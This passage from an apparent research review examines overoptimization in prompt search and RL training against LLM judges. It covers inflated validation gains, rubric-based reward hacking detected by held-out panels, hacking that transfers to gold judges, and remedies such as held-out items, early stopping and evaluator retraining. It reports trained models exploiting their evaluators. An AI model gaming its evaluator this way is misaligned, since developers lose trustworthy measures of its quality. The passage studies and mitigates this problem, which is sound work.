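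*PACE* (2026) proposes another test, which bets on the items where the rewrite and the current instruction get different results. It starts with one unit, bets half its total on each of these items, and accepts the rewrite once it reaches 20 units. That takes at least eight more wins than losses, which 16 items rarely provide. The test limits the chance of a false acceptance to 5% per decision, so over a run of 20 independent decisions the chance of at least one could be as high as 64%. Hu and Tang add that even the 5% limit requires fresh items and a rewrite chosen without looking at the scores.

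Hu and Tang tested drawing new selection items in every generation in only one setting, TREC with 64 items and three runs. The loops with fresh items accepted twice as many rewrites as those that reused items, but their true gain was smaller, 14.4 points compared with 21.3. Fresh items remove the inherited luck, but they also remove the hidden threshold, so more harmful rewrites can get through. Three runs are too few to settle this, and the loops with fresh items also had fewer valid rewrites to choose from.

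The same overstatement occurs in published tools. GEPA, an optimizer that rewrites instructions after examining failures, returns the candidate with the best validation score. Hu and Tang ran GEPA again on a program it had already optimized. With 16 validation items, it reported gains of 25.0 points on both TREC and Banking77, but the true gains were 1.6 and 4.1. With 256 items, it reported gains of 3.0 and 3.7, and the true gains were 0.8 and 1.9. The larger set made the reported gains far more accurate but did not produce better programs, partly because GEPA could test only about a tenth as many candidates.

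### Remedies with evidence behind them

The best-supported remedy for inflated reports is to keep some labeled items out of the search and use them only to measure the result. In Hu and Tang's loops with 16 selection items, scoring the starting and current instructions on 64 unused items took a tenth of the normal evaluation budget. This removed an average bias of 10.8 points and cut the typical error of the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7. Detecting a gain of only a few points would take several hundred such items. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) also recommends using held-out items to report the results of prompt searches.

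Evaluators need the same protection when developers tune them. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a judge tuned on 15 code directories matched human labels 80% of the time on those directories, but only 51.9% on the full set of 54 repositories.

Held-out evaluators can reveal overoptimization where exact answers are unavailable. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, with GPT-4o-mini checking each response against a list of criteria. A panel of three stronger models from different companies judged the results but took no part in training. GPT-4o-mini's scores rose throughout, while the panel's leveled off. Early in the medical run, the panel unanimously rejected 39% of the criteria that GPT-4o-mini had newly counted as met, and by the end it rejected 65%. With the stronger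 GPT-OSS-120B as the training evaluator, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%.

A held-out evaluator can't reveal mistakes it shares with the training evaluator. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), models trained against judges that reason before scoring also earned rising scores from a separate "gold-standard" judge. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on evaluator errors, describes a case of this kind as reward hacking that had transferred to the gold judge. Mahmoud and colleagues found that even after training with the stronger evaluator, judges working from the criteria preferred the trained model, while judges without them preferred the original. A panel that applies the same incomplete criteria can't detect what the criteria omit.

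Early stopping also works when the signal to stop comes from outside the training reward. Rentschler and Roberts could avoid the collapse by using accuracy on labeled problems to decide when to stop, though the generator would still have exploited the evaluator if training had continued. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs neither labels nor a panel. They put the criteria in the model's prompt, collect its responses, and measure how much less probable those responses are under the model when the criteria are removed. This gap shrinks as the model learns to meet the criteria without seeing them in the prompt. In all four of their main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 training steps of the panel's highest score. This is promising, but any fault in the criteria also affects the signal.

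Developers can also retrain the evaluator on the current generator's responses, which most directly addresses the broken condition in Corollary 8. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) did this for four rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, using a gold reward model to supply the labels. Overoptimization decreased from round to round, and training each new reward model on all the labels collected so far worked best. Gains shrank after the third round, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth. All models except the gold model had at most 410 million parameters, and, as in other experiments with gold models, the results cannot reveal biases in the gold model's own labels.

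### Choosing training prompts by disagreement

Using disagreement to choose training data is still only a proposal. Afrin and Shihab tested it with direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. Starting from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, they trained two versions for three rounds each, one on the prompts where the evaluators disagreed most and the other on the same number of random prompts. For both versions, the ensemble's mean score determined which response was labeled preferred.

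They repeated the comparison with three random seeds and scored the results with a held-out judge on 120 prompts. Selecting by disagreement did better by 0.035, 0.033 and 0.002 across the seeds. The mean difference is 0.023, with a 95% interval from −0.023 to 0.069, so the effect could be harmful, zero or useful.

With only three seeds, the significance test could not have given a clear answer. It calculates how often a mean difference at least this far from zero would arise if the sign of each seed's difference were random. Three seeds allow eight combinations of signs, and two of them, all positive and all negative, always give a mean at least as far from zero as the observed one. The two-sided p-value therefore can't be lower than 2/8, or 0.25, which is what Afrin and Shihab obtained. Reaching 0.05 takes at least six seeds. The 120 prompts can't make up for the lack of seeds, because they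 all test the same few trained models.

Running more seeds would not by itself show what caused a benefit. Prompts that cause disagreement may also be longer or harder, or may change the model more in training. Afrin and Shihab describe controls that match the two groups on these properties but have not run them. The held-out judge may also share the ensemble's errors. In the normal model, disagreement is independent of the mean error, so choosing prompts by disagreement would leave the shared mistakes in the preference labels.
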